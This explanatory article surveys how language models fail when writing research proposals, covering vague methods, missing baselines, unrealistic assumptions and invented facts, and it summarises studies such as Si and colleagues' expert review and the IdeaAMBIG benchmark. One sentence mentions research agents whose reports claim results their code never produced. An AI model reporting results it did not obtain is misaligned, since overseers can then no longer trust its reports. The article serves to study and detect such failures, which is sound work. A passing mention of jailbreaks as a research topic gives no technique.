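# How Language Models Fail When Proposing Research Ideas: Hallucination, Missing Baselines, Unrealistic Assumptions and Vague Plans

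## Research ideas and how language models are asked to write them

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write scientific research proposals. Given a topic, a model produces a question, a method for answering it and a list of experiments, usually in fluent academic prose. Some of these proposals turn out to be seriously flawed when read closely. The model may cite a paper that does not exist, leave out the comparison that would show whether the method works, assume data that nobody has, or describe the central step so vaguely that two readers would implement it differently. Researchers have studied these failures mostly in machine learning, where an experiment is usually a computer program, and less often in medicine, economics and other sciences.

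A research idea is a proposed question or hypothesis together with a method for answering it, before anyone has run an experiment. It can be only a few sentences long, like those Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025) extracted from the abstracts of published papers for *Idea2Plan*. One of these ideas is to measure how much jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety restrictions, worsen the model's answers. The researcher takes harmless questions with known answers, makes a model refuse them, applies several jailbreaks, and compares the jailbroken answers with the model's ordinary ones.

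A research plan specifies the steps, data, comparisons and measures the researcher will use. A plan for the jailbreak idea would list the questions, models and jailbreaks, and define "worse". Two researchers could write different plans for this idea, using different datasets for example, and both could be sound. Only a finished paper contains results and an account of what the researchers did, rather than what they planned to do.

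### The parts of an experiment

Suppose a researcher thinks that a language model will make fewer mistakes about geography if it checks its own answers. In the researcher's method, the model answers a question, writes a few checking questions, and then answers those in a fresh session where it cannot see its first answer. To test this, the researcher collects a dataset of 100 questions with known answers. The researcher measures performance with a metric, in this case accuracy, which is the number of correct answers divided by the total number of answers.

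Suppose the new method scores 72%. That figure means little without a baseline, an existing or simpler method for comparison, such as the same model answering the same questions once with no checking. If the baseline scores 60%, the new method improves the score by 12 points, but if the baseline scores 75%, the checking made the results worse. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* treats the baseline as the minimum a new model has to beat to be useful. With only 100 questions, a gap of two or three points could easily be luck, so the researcher should also test whether the difference is statistically significant.

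An ablation removes one component of a method to see what that component contributes. Here the researcher could let the model see its first answer while it checks. If accuracy stays at 72%, hiding the answer contributed nothing.

A control is a comparison that changes only the supposed cause, to rule out another explanation. Checking makes the model write more, and models often answer better when they write more before answering. In the control, the model therefore writes just as much but checks nothing. If it still reaches 72%, the gain comes from the extra writing, not the checking. Comparing the new method with the baseline can't show this, because they differ in both checking and the amount of writing.

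### The proposal template

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), a Stanford study, provided the template for much of the later work. It compared ideas from an LLM with ideas from human researchers in natural language processing. All the ideas were about prompting, which changes only the instructions a model receives and needs little hardware, and they covered seven topics such as factuality, coding and mathematics. The researchers and the LLM worked from the same topic descriptions, template and example, so that neither side could win by supplying more detail. An LLM then edited every proposal into one writing style.

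The worked example summarises a published method, Chain-of-Verification, which resembles the self-checking in the geography experiment. The template has seven fields:

1. Title. One line that states the main research question and could serve as the title of the eventual paper.
2. Problem statement. The writer defines the problem and argues that it matters. In the example, the problem is that models produce plausible but false statements of fact.
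3. Motivation. This field holds the argument for the idea: why existing methods fall short, where the new one came from, and why it ought to beat the baselines. The example sorts earlier remedies into three groups (correction during training, correction while the model writes, and help from outside tools) and then proposes something simpler that needs only the model itself.
4. Proposed method. The writer describes all the essential steps. The example has four: draft an answer, write verification questions about it, answer those questions, revise the draft.
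5. Step-by-step experiment plan. Every step should be executable as written, with datasets, models, metrics and sample prompts. The example names two datasets, one of factual questions and one of biographies, and three models.
6. Test case examples. The writer works through at least two inputs by hand, one on which the baseline fails and one on which the new method succeeds. In the example, the baseline lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg as politicians born in New York. The verification questions bring out that Clinton was born in Chicago and Bloomberg in Boston, and the revised list drops both.
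7. Fallback plan. The writer says what to do if the method fails. The example suggests checking each step in turn: whether the verification questions were relevant, whether the answers were right, and whether the revision improved anything.

The template's test cases give expected outputs, and nobody has run the prompts for a new idea yet, so a success there is only a prediction. The instructions for the experiment plan mention datasets, models and metrics but not baselines or ablations. Baselines come up under motivation and test cases, and ablations only in the fallback plan, as something to offer if the project turns into an analysis paper. The worked example has one baseline, asking the model directly, and no ablation. Its experiment plan, rather than its method field, specifies that the model must answer the verification questions without seeing its draft, which is important because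 the model may otherwise repeat its mistakes.

### From a topic to a ranked list

Si and colleagues built their idea generator on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a now-dated model from June 2024. They deliberately kept the generator simple, so its procedure is easy to follow.

The agent first searches the literature. The model writes requests to Semantic Scholar, an online index of scientific papers, to search by keyword, look up a paper, or fetch the references of a paper it has already found. Each request builds on the results of earlier ones. The agent keeps the top 20 papers from each request and stops once it has 120. The model then scores every paper from 1 to 10, favouring those that are relevant to the topic, contain computational experiments and could inspire new projects.

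Next the model writes 4,000 short "seed" ideas on each topic. Si and colleagues expected only a small fraction to be any good, so they generated many and searched among them. The prompt includes worked examples and the titles of earlier ideas, with a request not to repeat those ideas. Half of the time it also includes the titles and abstracts of ten retrieved papers, picked at random to increase variety.

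The model still repeats itself, and removing duplicates eliminates most of the seeds. A small language model turns each seed into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The agent then computes the cosine of the angle between every two lists, which is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if the texts have little in common. The agent treats two ideas as duplicates if they score above 0.8, a threshold Si and colleagues chose by inspecting pairs. This threshold lets some similar ideas through. For example, "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting" scored 0.77, so they counted as separate ideas.

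The model expands the surviving seeds into full proposals in the seven-field template, which the agent then filters for novelty and feasibility. To check novelty, the agent retrieves the ten papers most relevant to each proposal and drops the proposal if the model judges any of them equivalent to it. The feasibility filter removes proposals that need extensive manual labour or more hardware than a typical academic lab has. It also removes proposals that contradict themselves, for example by assuming access to a model only through its public interface and then planning experiments on its internal weights.

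The last step is to rank the proposals. Si and colleagues found that LLMs were poor at predicting a paper's review score directly but more useful when asked to pick the better of two papers, so they ran a five-round Swiss-system tournament. Each round pairs proposals with similar scores and the winner gains a point, which gives every proposal a final score between 0 and 5. To choose the model that judges the pairs, they took 1,200 submissions to a machine learning conference, rewritten as proposals, and tested how well each candidate model could tell accepted papers from rejected ones. Because all of those submissions described completed research, the test could not show whether the ranker would detect a proposal that nobody could carry out.

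### Agents that also run the experiments

The Stanford agent stopped at the ranked list, but research agents of 2026 generally go on to run the experiments and write the report. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes one such agent, the AI Scientist. It builds an archive of ideas, each with a title, a rationale and an experimental plan, and discards any too close to existing papers. It then writes code, runs experiments in four stages ending with ablation, drafts a paper and reviews it.

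*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) first reproduces the best existing method on a small part of the data, then tests the most novel ideas against it there and drops those that do clearly worse. Ideas that beat the baseline are tested on the full data, and the best one then goes through ablations, which can remove components that contribute nothing. *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) also has a separate stage for building baselines and ablations, and it checks the work at every stage against a rubric. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), an automated executor implements a model's ideas and returns the results to the model, which uses them to propose better ones. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler setup, giving ordinary coding agents a subject area and short guidelines and leaving the rest to them.

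Such systems can use measured results instead of guesses to decide which idea is best. The proposal is also read by an agent, which can fill a gap in the plan with code and carry on where a human student might stop and ask. By contrast, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, while people still judge which ideas to pursue.

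### How people and models assess proposals

Running the experiments is the surest test of a research idea, but it is slow and expensive, and in medicine it can be unethical. Most assessments therefore judge only the written idea, commonly through expert review, rubrics or LLM judges. These methods can be combined, since a rubric is a list of requirements that either a person or a model can check.

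Si and colleagues recruited 79 researchers to review the proposals without knowing which came from a model. The reviewers agreed not to use AI tools. They scored each proposal from 1 to 10 on novelty, feasibility, expected effectiveness, excitement and overall quality, and justified each score in two or three sentences. They followed written definitions for the scales. Feasibility, for example, means that a typical computer science PhD student could carry out the project within one to two months, with ample access to commercial models but little computing hardware. A 1 means that the idea makes no sense or that nobody could implement its experiments, and a 6 means that the student could manage with reasonable planning. For expected effectiveness, reviewers predicted how far the idea would beat existing baselines. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, calls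 human grading the "gold standard" for quality, though slow and costly.

With a rubric, the marker checks a list of requirements one at a time instead of judging by general impression. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used a model to extract a research goal and ten requirements from each of thousands of papers. One goal is to build a system that automatically improves the instructions that tell language models how to use software tools. Some of its requirements restate the goal, such as that the system must run without human help, while others go beyond it, such as that the system must decide when to stop revising. The marker counts a requirement as met only if the relevant part of the plan satisfies it and violates none of seven general guidelines, which include being specific, cost-efficient and free of overlooked flaws. The score is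 the share of requirements met, so a plan that meets seven of the ten scores 0.7.

Requirements that come from a single paper can favour that paper's own solution. For example, one of the ten requirements for the tool-instruction goal is that the system imitate how humans learn by trial and error, but a good plan might well use another method. Huang and colleagues try to avoid this problem by asking only about choices that any reasonable plan should address. Their rubrics consist of yes/no questions in five sections, and a plan's score is the average of its section scores. For the jailbreak idea, one question is whether the plan defines a measure of how useful the answers remain after a successful jailbreak.

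An LLM judge is a language model that grades or labels another model's output. It can mark a plan against a rubric, as in both of these studies, or choose the better of two proposals, as in the Stanford tournament. LLM judges are cheap enough to grade thousands of plans, but a judge can mark the same plan differently on different runs, and Anthropic advises checking their marks against those of human experts. The discussion of detection methods covers how far to trust them.

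When an agent has also run the experiments, the judge can examine its trajectory, the full record of the run, including the plan, code, logs, data and report. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of judge on such records, a model that read the transcript in a single pass and an agent that could open the files and run the code. The agent judge can notice when a report claims a result that the code never produced. A proposal that nobody has carried out has no trajectory, so a human or machine judge can assess only its text.

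## A classification: required elements left out and faulty elements put in

The best-known list of failures in model-written research ideas comes from a 2024 Stanford study by Si and colleagues, who mainly wanted to know whether experts would rate a model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers.

### The 2024 expert study

Forty-nine researchers each wrote one idea within ten days, for $300. For each of these ideas, the generator built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced one on the same topic. The first author picked a third set of 49 from the generator's ideas by hand instead of relying on the model's ranking. The two AI sets shared 17 ideas. The 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews, two to four per idea, and spent about half an hour on each.

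The LLM that edited the proposals into one style was instructed not to add or drop any details, so that any gaps in a proposal would remain. In a small test on the rewritten proposals, experts who tried to tell AI ideas from human ones were right 50% of the time, the same as chance.

Reviewers gave the AI ideas an average novelty score of 5.64 out of 10, against 4.84 for the human ideas. This difference was statistically significant, and it remained so when Si and colleagues averaged the reviews of each idea first and when they compared the scores each reviewer gave to the two sets. On feasibility, the AI ideas averaged 6.34 and the human ideas 6.61. That difference was not significant in any of the three analyses and could easily be due to chance, though the paper's abstract describes the AI ideas as slightly weaker on feasibility.

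The reviewers often disagreed. Si and colleagues split them into two halves and checked whether both halves sorted the same ideas into the top and bottom quarters. Agreement was 56%, compared with 50% for guessing and 66% for reviewers of finished papers at a large machine learning conference. Reviewers' overall scores also had almost no correlation with their feasibility scores (0.10, where 1 is a perfect correlation), compared with 0.73 for novelty. A proposal could therefore get a high overall score even if its reviewers doubted it was feasible.

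### The seven failure modes

To find patterns in the written comments, Si and colleagues had Claude 3.5 extract the main points from all the reviews and group them. They then checked and named the groups by hand. Seven groups describe failures of the AI ideas:

1. Vague implementation details. One method included a weighted sum, and the reviewer could not tell how to compute it.
2. Misuse of datasets. One proposal treated StereoSet, a collection of statements about social groups, as a set of questions and answers.
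3. Missing or inappropriate baselines. One reviewer wanted a comparison with simply asking the model to recall a few relevant facts before it answers.
4. Unrealistic assumptions. One idea depended on a model accurately flagging its own false statements.
5. Excessive demand for resources. One plan involved further training of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, although the generator had instructions to consider feasibility.
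6. Weak motivation. One reviewer saw no reason to expect that the method would make answers more factual.
7. Neglect of existing best practice. One proposal showed no awareness of what other researchers had already tried.

Si and colleagues published no counts for these groups, so the list can't show which failure was most common. It also can't show that people avoid these failures. One human-written proposal, "Autoprompting", was criticized for lacking a final evaluation metric and barely describing its baseline. Brevity alone doesn't explain vagueness, because the AI proposals averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902.

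### Omissions and faulty inclusions

The seven modes summarize complaints, and some of them combine different problems. "Missing or inappropriate baselines", for example, covers both a plan with nothing to compare against and a plan with the wrong comparison. A simpler classification sorts failures by how someone would fix them. An omission can be fixed by adding to the proposal, while a faulty inclusion has to be removed or replaced.

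A proposal can leave out method details, baselines and ablations, prior work, or the motivation (the reasons to expect the method to succeed). It can also include invented facts, unrealistic assumptions, data or metrics that don't suit the question, or steps that cost too much.

Readers find the two types of failure in different ways. A reader can notice an omission only by knowing what should be there, so a checklist helps. A checklist is less help with a faulty element, which can look normal. The StereoSet proposal would satisfy the item "names a dataset", and only a reader who knows the dataset would object.

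The seven modes do not include invented facts, but this is only weak evidence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented none. The review form had no question about whether the sources existed, and the instructions for the style rewrite included deleting any citation that was only a number.

### Three later schemes

Researchers have since classified the failures for other purposes. Goel and colleagues based their seven grading guidelines partly on the 2024 list and partly on existing rubrics, such as HealthBench for medical answers.

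Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaAMBIG*, studied whether a description of a method is complete enough to implement. They reconstructed these descriptions from published papers and code, so their examples are mostly not LLM proposals. They borrowed their three types of defect from software engineering, where developers have long had to build programs from imperfect specifications. The self-checking method for geography questions can illustrate all three:

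- Incompleteness: the plan omits whether the model can see its first answer while it checks.
- Ambiguity: according to the plan, the model answers the checking questions "separately", which could mean apart from one another or apart from the first answer.
- Inconsistency: the method description hides the first answer from the model, but the sample prompt includes it.

Fei and colleagues studied complete runs by research agents and found 45 failure patterns, six of them in the ideation stage. An agent can fixate on one narrow hypothesis, choose a hypothesis that no result could disprove, or rediscover something already known. It can also underestimate the resources the work requires, choose a metric that doesn't reflect the goal, or design an experiment that doesn't test its hypothesis.

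The table matches the three schemes to the two-part classification. A dash means that the scheme has no category for that failure.

| Failure | Goel and colleagues: guideline violated | Ma and colleagues: type of defect | Fei and colleagues: pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission: method details | Detailed, specific solution | Incompleteness, ambiguity | – |
| Omission: baselines and ablations | – | Incompleteness, if the plan includes a baseline but not the details needed to build it | None in ideation; "baseline and ablation deficit" in the analysis stage |
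| Omission: prior work | – | – | Redundant discovery |
| Omission: motivation and alternatives | Well-justified rationale | – | Frame-lock and tunnel vision |
| Omission: anything the grader's rubric requires | Handles all criteria | – | – |
| Faulty inclusion: invented facts | – | – | None in ideation; "hallucinated evidence" in the retrieval stage |
| Faulty inclusion: unrealistic assumptions | No overlooked flaws | – | – |
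| Faulty inclusion: unsuitable data, metrics or tests | No overlooked flaws | – | Unfalsifiable hypothesis, metric misalignment, hypothesis-experiment mismatch |
| Faulty inclusion: excessive cost | Cost and effort efficient | – | Feasibility misjudgement |
| Faulty inclusion: contradictory statements | Consistent with overall plan | Inconsistency | – |
| Faulty inclusion: harmful steps | No ethical issues | – | – |

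The gaps in the table mostly reflect the material each group examined. Fei and colleagues have no ideation pattern for a vague method, probably because the agent that writes the plan also writes the code. It fills any gap itself, and the problem appears later, if at all, as code that differs from the proposed method. Ma and colleagues deliberately leave out the merit of the idea, so a clear description of a hopeless method passes their test. The guideline "no overlooked flaws" is so broad that an author learns little about what to fix from knowing only that a proposal violates it.

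### What makes an element required

Leaving out an element is a failure only if the proposal needed it. Researchers judge whether it was needed by at least four standards: the template, the norms of the field, the stated goal and the needs of whoever will implement the plan.

A template is the easiest standard to apply because anyone can see an empty field, but it is also easy to satisfy with filler. The Stanford template requires the expected output for each test case. In "Temporal Dependency Unfolding", an AI-written proposal about generating code, most of those outputs are placeholders, such as a note that a list of variables will go there. The three reviewers didn't mention this in their comments, and the proposal's average overall score of 6.7 tied for the highest among the eight examples that Si and colleagues printed in full.

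A field's norms include requirements that no template lists. Machine learning reviewers expect an ablation for a method with several components, and medical reviewers expect a trial to have a control group. But norms change as new methods appear, and reviewers know different parts of the literature, so one reviewer may consider a baseline essential when another has never heard of it.

The stated goal provides a more specific standard. The rubric that Goel and colleagues used for improving software-tool instructions also requires features that the goal doesn't mention, such as trying a wide variety of uses for each tool and working with several language models. Machine learning experts rated such requirements for 100 research goals and considered 84% of them at least necessary for a good plan. A grader using these rubrics would therefore sometimes penalise a plan for omitting something the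 experts considered unnecessary.

Ma and colleagues define a description as ready when a competent implementer could build a faithful first version from it without guessing at anything central to the method. It is not ready if two such people could settle the same point differently, end up with different methods, and find nothing to show which one the author intended. Such a point is a method-defining detail. Random seeds, hardware, file paths and conventional training settings can be left unspecified. In the geography experiment, the researcher need not specify which computer to use, but must specify whether the model sees its first answer.

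This standard is the most precise of the four, but a plan can meet it and still produce an experiment that proves nothing. It works better combined with the goal. An element is then required if, without it, the implementer would have to guess a detail that defines the method, or the results could not answer the question. By this rule, a missing baseline is an omission, but a missing random seed usually isn't. Prior work and motivation need a separate justification, because the experiment can run without them. A supervisor or funder needs them earlier, to decide whether the experiment is worth running.

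### Cases that are hard to classify

An unstated assumption can be both an omission and a faulty inclusion. In "LLM Directed Retrieval Querying", a human-written proposal from the Stanford study, a model splits a question into smaller ones and searches for documents on each. One reviewer pointed out that this assumes the smaller questions are independent. The proposal doesn't mention the assumption, and its own example, about the region of a village that gave its name to a beer, casts doubt on it. One of the smaller questions is which country "this village" is in, which makes sense only to someone who already knows which village it is.

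Stating the assumption would repair the omission, and that would be enough if the assumption were true. But it often isn't, and the method would still depend on it. An assumption like this should be labeled both an omission and a faulty inclusion, and the faulty inclusion is the more serious problem.

Weak baselines are easier to classify by how they would be fixed. Suppose the geography plan compares the new method only with a model that answers at random. Adding an ordinary model would improve the plan, but deleting the random one would not, so the failure is an omission. If the plan includes an ordinary model but gives it harder questions than it gives the new method, the comparison is unfair and has to be replaced, so it is a faulty inclusion.

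Contradictions are faulty inclusions by the same test, because the repair is to delete one of the two conflicting statements. But only the author knows which one to delete. Until the author decides, the implementer lacks information, just as when a detail is missing, so Ma and colleagues count inconsistency as a gap in the specification.

Frame-lock, the failure to explore alternatives, sometimes involves a faulty element as well as an omission. In one case that Fei and colleagues describe, an agent running on Qwen3.7-Max was working on battery degradation. It read the paper that contained a suitable method, acknowledged that the method worked, and then pursued a different question about operating conditions. It also mentioned an alternative approach based on existing data, but dismissed it. A longer list of alternatives would not have helped, because the agent needed to replace its question.

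Ma and colleagues handle such overlaps by giving each case one label, for the defect that most obstructs implementation. Even with this rule, their annotators agreed only moderately well while developing the scheme. Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) was 0.72 for the three types and 0.61 for the finer categories. It rose to 0.89 for the three types when two annotators later labelled cases from the finished collection. Fei and colleagues let one agent run carry several labels. A single mistake can therefore add to several totals, so their counts are not directly comparable with those from *IdeaAMBIG*.

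### A marked-up example: Semantic Divergence Minimization

These failures occur together in "Semantic Divergence Minimization: Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models through Iterative Concept Grounding," one of the Stanford study's eight randomly chosen example proposals. The study's appendix on authorship lists it as AI-generated. Its three reviewers gave it overall scores of 5, 3 and 2, an average of 3.3.

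The proposal assumes that models hallucinate, or state false things as fact, when their reasoning drifts from the meaning of the question. In its method, the model writes one step of reasoning and lists the key concepts in the question. It then rates from 0 to 10 how similar the step is to those concepts. If the rating is below a threshold, the model rewrites the step, and it repeats this "until convergence or maximum iterations".

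The experiment plan uses two datasets, HotpotQA, which has 7,405 questions that require combining several facts, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 school mathematics problems. GPT-4 is the main model, with GPT-3.5-turbo for comparison. The two baselines are asking the model directly and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

All three reviewers gave the proposal only 3 for expected effectiveness, although it fills every field of the template and includes dataset sizes, metrics and sample prompts. Their feasibility scores were 5, 9 and 8.

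| Part of the proposal | Reviewer's complaint | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Premise that hallucinations drift from the question | Most hallucinations are on topic but get a precise fact wrong | Faulty inclusion: unrealistic assumption |
| A model checks the steps | The checking model may hallucinate too | Faulty inclusion: unrealistic assumption |
| Concepts and similarity | The procedure is vague and missing from the worked examples | Omission: method details |
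| Similarity threshold | Someone has to tune it by hand for each dataset | Faulty inclusion: excessive cost |
| GSM8K problems | The mathematics is so simple that nearly every step will resemble the question | Faulty inclusion: unsuitable data |
| Claim to a new approach | Similar methods already exist | Omission: prior work |
| Evaluation | It is too simple and not comprehensive | Omission: too general to classify further |

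The complaint about the premise is the most damaging. Suppose the question is whether the actor Alec Guinness or the singer Billie Holiday was born first, and the model writes that Guinness was born in 1916. He was born in 1914 and Holiday in 1915, so the error changes the answer. But the false sentence is about Guinness's birth, as the question is, so it would get a high similarity rating and pass the check.

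The reviewers also seem to have pictured different methods. One discussed similarity in terms of embeddings, lists of numbers like those the Stanford agent used to find duplicate ideas. Another assumed that an LLM would judge similarity. A sample prompt later in the experiment plan supports the second reading, so this information is partly there, but not in the description of the method. Other details are absent from the proposal, such as a definition of "convergence" and what happens to a step that still fails after the last attempt.

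The reviewers did not all share the complaint about prior work. One had never seen a similar method and gave it 8 for novelty, while the others gave it 4 and 3. The reviewer who gave it 4 named two papers on keeping summaries factual by constraining what the model writes, and the one who gave it 3 compared it to methods in which a model criticises its own reasoning. If that last comparison is right, the plan also lacks a baseline, because neither of its two baselines includes self-criticism. The plan also lacks a control for the number of attempts. The model gets many more attempts under the new method than under the baselines, and there is no comparison in which it gets extra attempts without the similarity check.

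Some failures don't appear in the reviews. The template requires a test case on which the baseline fails, but the baseline gets both of the proposal's examples right. In the first, it answers that Guinness was born before Holiday. In the second, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she eats three and she sells the rest for $2 each. The baseline answers that she makes $182 a week (13 × $2 × 7). The proposal also has a few lines praising the new method where it should show the method's output. The missing outputs are an omission, and the examples are a faulty inclusion because they show no baseline failure for the new method to fix.

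The reviewers also didn't mention a problem with the tuning. The plan tries thresholds of 5, 6 and 7 and limits of 3, 5 and 7 attempts, but sets aside no separate questions for choosing among them. If the researcher picks the best setting on the same questions used for the final results, the new method gets an unfair advantage over baselines that have no settings to tune.

Fixing the experiment plan would probably not have made this a good proposal. The reviewer who gave it an overall score of 3 rated the idea itself at around 4 and deducted about a point for the plan. Better baselines and a separate tuning set might have recovered that point, but the method would still accept any false statement that stayed on topic.

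## Vague plans: missing details of the method

In the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, two reviewers of the AI-written idea "Semantic Divergence Minimization" imagined different methods because its description did not define how to measure similarity. A reviewer of another AI-written idea could not tell how CLIP, a model that matches images with text, would connect to the language model. Another reviewer found an idea so general that they could not judge whether it was publishable.

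### The two-implementers test

Vagueness is subjective, so Ma and colleagues had their annotators apply the readiness standard by asking whether two competent people could build different methods from the same description, with nothing to show which one the author intended. The annotators assume that both people have standard software libraries, know the usual form of any standard component the text names, and use ordinary defaults for everything else. Annotators may not fill gaps from their own memory of the original paper. An implementation's results need not match the published numbers exactly.

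An author can omit routine details such as random seeds, and can also leave a choice open on purpose. The human-written proposal "LLM Directed Retrieval Querying" tells the researcher to select a retriever, the component that searches for documents, "such as an E5 or BGE model". The choice of retriever would affect the results but not the method, which is to split a question into smaller ones and search for each.

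Numerical settings are harder to classify. Ma and colleagues treat a missing batch size (the number of examples a model processes between updates) as routine, but they count a setting as a gap if the results depend heavily on it and the description gives no way to choose it. In one of their cases, a paper's rule for choosing its algorithm's parameter λ depends on quantities that nobody knows in practice. The author later recommended trying a range of values.

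A short description of a method can still be specific. For example, two people given the description "Ask the model the same question five times and return its most common answer" would implement nearly the same thing.

### A well-rated example: Linguistic Pivot Constellation

"Linguistic Pivot Constellation" is one of eight proposals that Si and colleagues printed in full, and their appendix on authorship lists it as AI-generated. Its three reviewers gave it overall scores of 7, 6 and 7, and novelty scores of 9, 8 and 8. Its average overall score, 6.7, tied for the highest among the eight.

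The proposal is meant to help language models with languages that have little text available, such as Sicilian. For each target language, the researcher picks several related "pivot" languages and writes a prompt in each, with each prompt capturing a different aspect of the task. The model then "triangulates" the answer from the combined prompts. The researcher chooses the pivots by building a matrix of language similarity "based on language families and geographical proximity".

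One reviewer asked how to construct this matrix, which algorithm would determine similarity, and how to obtain the prompts in the other languages, but still gave the proposal 8 for feasibility. A second reviewer gave it 5, expecting the matrix and the prompts to take substantial effort. The third gave it 8 because the prompts looked straightforward and existing work could probably supply the matrix.

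The first reviewer's questions point to real gaps. The plan bases similarity on language family and geography but does not explain how to combine them. Maltese, for example, is related to Arabic, but its speakers live just south of Sicily. Someone implementing the plan would choose Arabic as a pivot if they gave more weight to language family, but Sicilian and Italian if they gave more weight to geography.

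The prompts are a bigger problem. In the proposal's test case, the model has to translate a Sicilian proverb about smoke and fire into English, and the prompt supplies the same proverb in Italian, Neapolitan and Latin. The proposal doesn't explain where these versions come from, and there are at least three possibilities:

- The model writes them itself. It must then already understand the Sicilian sentence, and any misunderstanding will carry over into the other versions.
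- They come from a dataset. The plan uses FLORES-101, which contains the same sentences in 101 languages. The model would then receive a correct Italian translation and could simply translate that into English.
- The prompts normally contain other sentences, as worked examples. The third reviewer seems to have read the proposal this way.

These are three different methods. The second would also make a high score almost meaningless, because the baselines would have no correct translation to work from.

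A reviewer's question does not always identify the most important gap. "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", another AI-generated proposal, received an average overall score of 6. Its method estimates how sure a model should be of an answer. The model solves a problem several times and judges how well the solutions in each pair support each other. The researcher then draws the solutions as a network and computes a single score from it. One reviewer said it was crucial to know whether the model would judge mutual support by prompting or in some other way, but the experiment plan already specifies prompting.

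The final step has a more serious gap, which none of the three reviewers mentioned. The plan suggests computing the score with a measure such as PageRank, which gives each point in a network a share of importance, with the shares adding up to 1. In the proposal's example, three solutions agree completely, so each gets about a third, but the proposal reports a score of 0.95. An implementer would have to invent the formula that turns three shares into one score. Averaging them would not work, because the average is one third whether or not the solutions agree.

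### The IdeaAMBIG benchmark

To test whether models notice such gaps, Ma and colleagues assembled 660 descriptions from existing research, so that the missing details were already known. Each description lacks one detail that defines the method and is paired with a complete version that includes it.

People ran into the 163 real gaps when they tried to use published methods. Of these, 121 come from GitHub, where researchers share code and readers can post questions, and 42 come from reports by researchers who tried to reproduce a paper. In one case, several learning agents update one after another, but the paper does not explain how they choose the order. The agents would behave differently depending on whether they draw a new order every round or keep one order throughout training. The author later clarified that they draw the order once and keep it.

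To make each of the 497 synthetic gaps, Ma and colleagues took a complete description and removed or blurred one detail. They based 358 of the gaps on papers that other researchers had successfully reproduced. The other 139 come from 43 projects in a later study by Si and colleagues, in which researchers carried out ideas proposed by humans and by AI. Two machine learning researchers judged 50 real and 50 synthetic cases without knowing which were which. They considered the gap realistic in 93% of their judgements on real cases and 91% on synthetic ones.

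The benchmark has three tasks:

1. Judging readiness. The model reads one description and decides whether it is ready to implement. Half of the descriptions are.
2. Locating the gap. The model reads an incomplete description, describes the gap and labels it with one of three types and one of ten finer categories.
3. Asking for the missing detail. The model receives the description and the gap, then writes a question for the author or an instruction to inspect something, such as the code. It succeeds if the response would settle the matter and the request does not assume an answer.

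One successful question from DeepSeek-V3.2 was about a paper that compared a mixture-of-experts layer, which uses only some of its sub-networks ("experts") for each word, with an ordinary layer that had as many parameters as the "activated" ones. The paper did not define "activated", so the size of this baseline was unclear. The question was whether the count included the shared expert that processes every word, the router that selects the other experts, or only the selected experts.

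### Results for 13 models

The 13 models range from commercial ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to small open-weight ones such as Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest on all three tasks with real gaps, although its lead over Claude Sonnet 5 on those tasks could be due to chance. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol with human experts, and all scores are out of 100.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, real gaps | GPT-5.6 Sol, synthetic gaps | Human experts, real gaps | Human experts, synthetic gaps |
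|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging readiness | 67.5 | 86.4 | 91.0 | 95.0 |
| Locating and labelling the gap | 9.6 | 12.2 | 52.0 | 65.0 |
| Asking for the detail, given the gap | 80.6 | 96.2 | 90.0 | 97.0 |

The human scores come from a sample of 50 real and 50 synthetic cases. Two researchers answered independently and a third settled their disagreements, which probably raised their scores. Even so, they located and correctly labelled only about half of the real gaps.

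Random guessing would score about 50 on the readiness task, and ten of the 13 models scored below that on real cases. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 61% of the incomplete descriptions and rejected 78% of the complete ones. Random guessing would very rarely do that badly on 200 descriptions, so some feature of the texts probably misled the model consistently. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 31% of the incomplete descriptions and rejected 34% of the complete ones, but it gave the right verdict with a reason that earned full marks in only 1.5% of cases.

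The score of 9.6 for locating gaps is an average over the finer categories, each weighted equally, so a success in a rare category counts for more. GPT-5.6 Sol found the gap and labelled it correctly in 7 of 163 cases (4.3%). If the labels are ignored, it found the right gap in 16% of cases, named a neighbouring problem in 18%, and named a different problem in 66%.

Some of these wrong answers were reasonable questions. One description of the part of an image model that finds keypoints (distinctive spots such as corners) omitted the final layer, which produces 65 numbers for each cell of the image. GPT-5.6 Sol instead asked whether an "8 × 8 cell grid" meant cells of 8 by 8 pixels or a grid of 8 by 8 cells. An implementer might well want to know that too.

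Ma and colleagues therefore tried a looser version of the task on 50 of the real cases. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 10% on this sample under the original rules and 40% when it had to describe the gap but not label it. Besides the scoring rule, the prompt was simplified and human graders replaced Claude Opus 4.8. The 40% figure is more relevant to a researcher who wants a model to check a plan, because they need to know what is missing, not its category.

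The model did better when the gap was larger. In real cases, it found the gap 34% of the time when a whole component was missing or undefined, but only 9% of the time when the gap was a single operation or an ambiguity inside an otherwise clear component. It also did better when it could give several answers. Ma and colleagues combined two synthetic gaps in each of 50 descriptions and let the model list every gap it was confident about. It listed 2.26 gaps on average and found at least one of the two in 64% of the descriptions.

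When given the gap, GPT-5.6 Sol usually wrote a good question. It scored 13.6 on the third task when it had to find the gap itself and 80.6 when the gap was supplied. Most of the remaining failures were questions that requested too little information. For example, one question covered which of two inputs should receive some extra data, but not a second setting that might have to change as a result.

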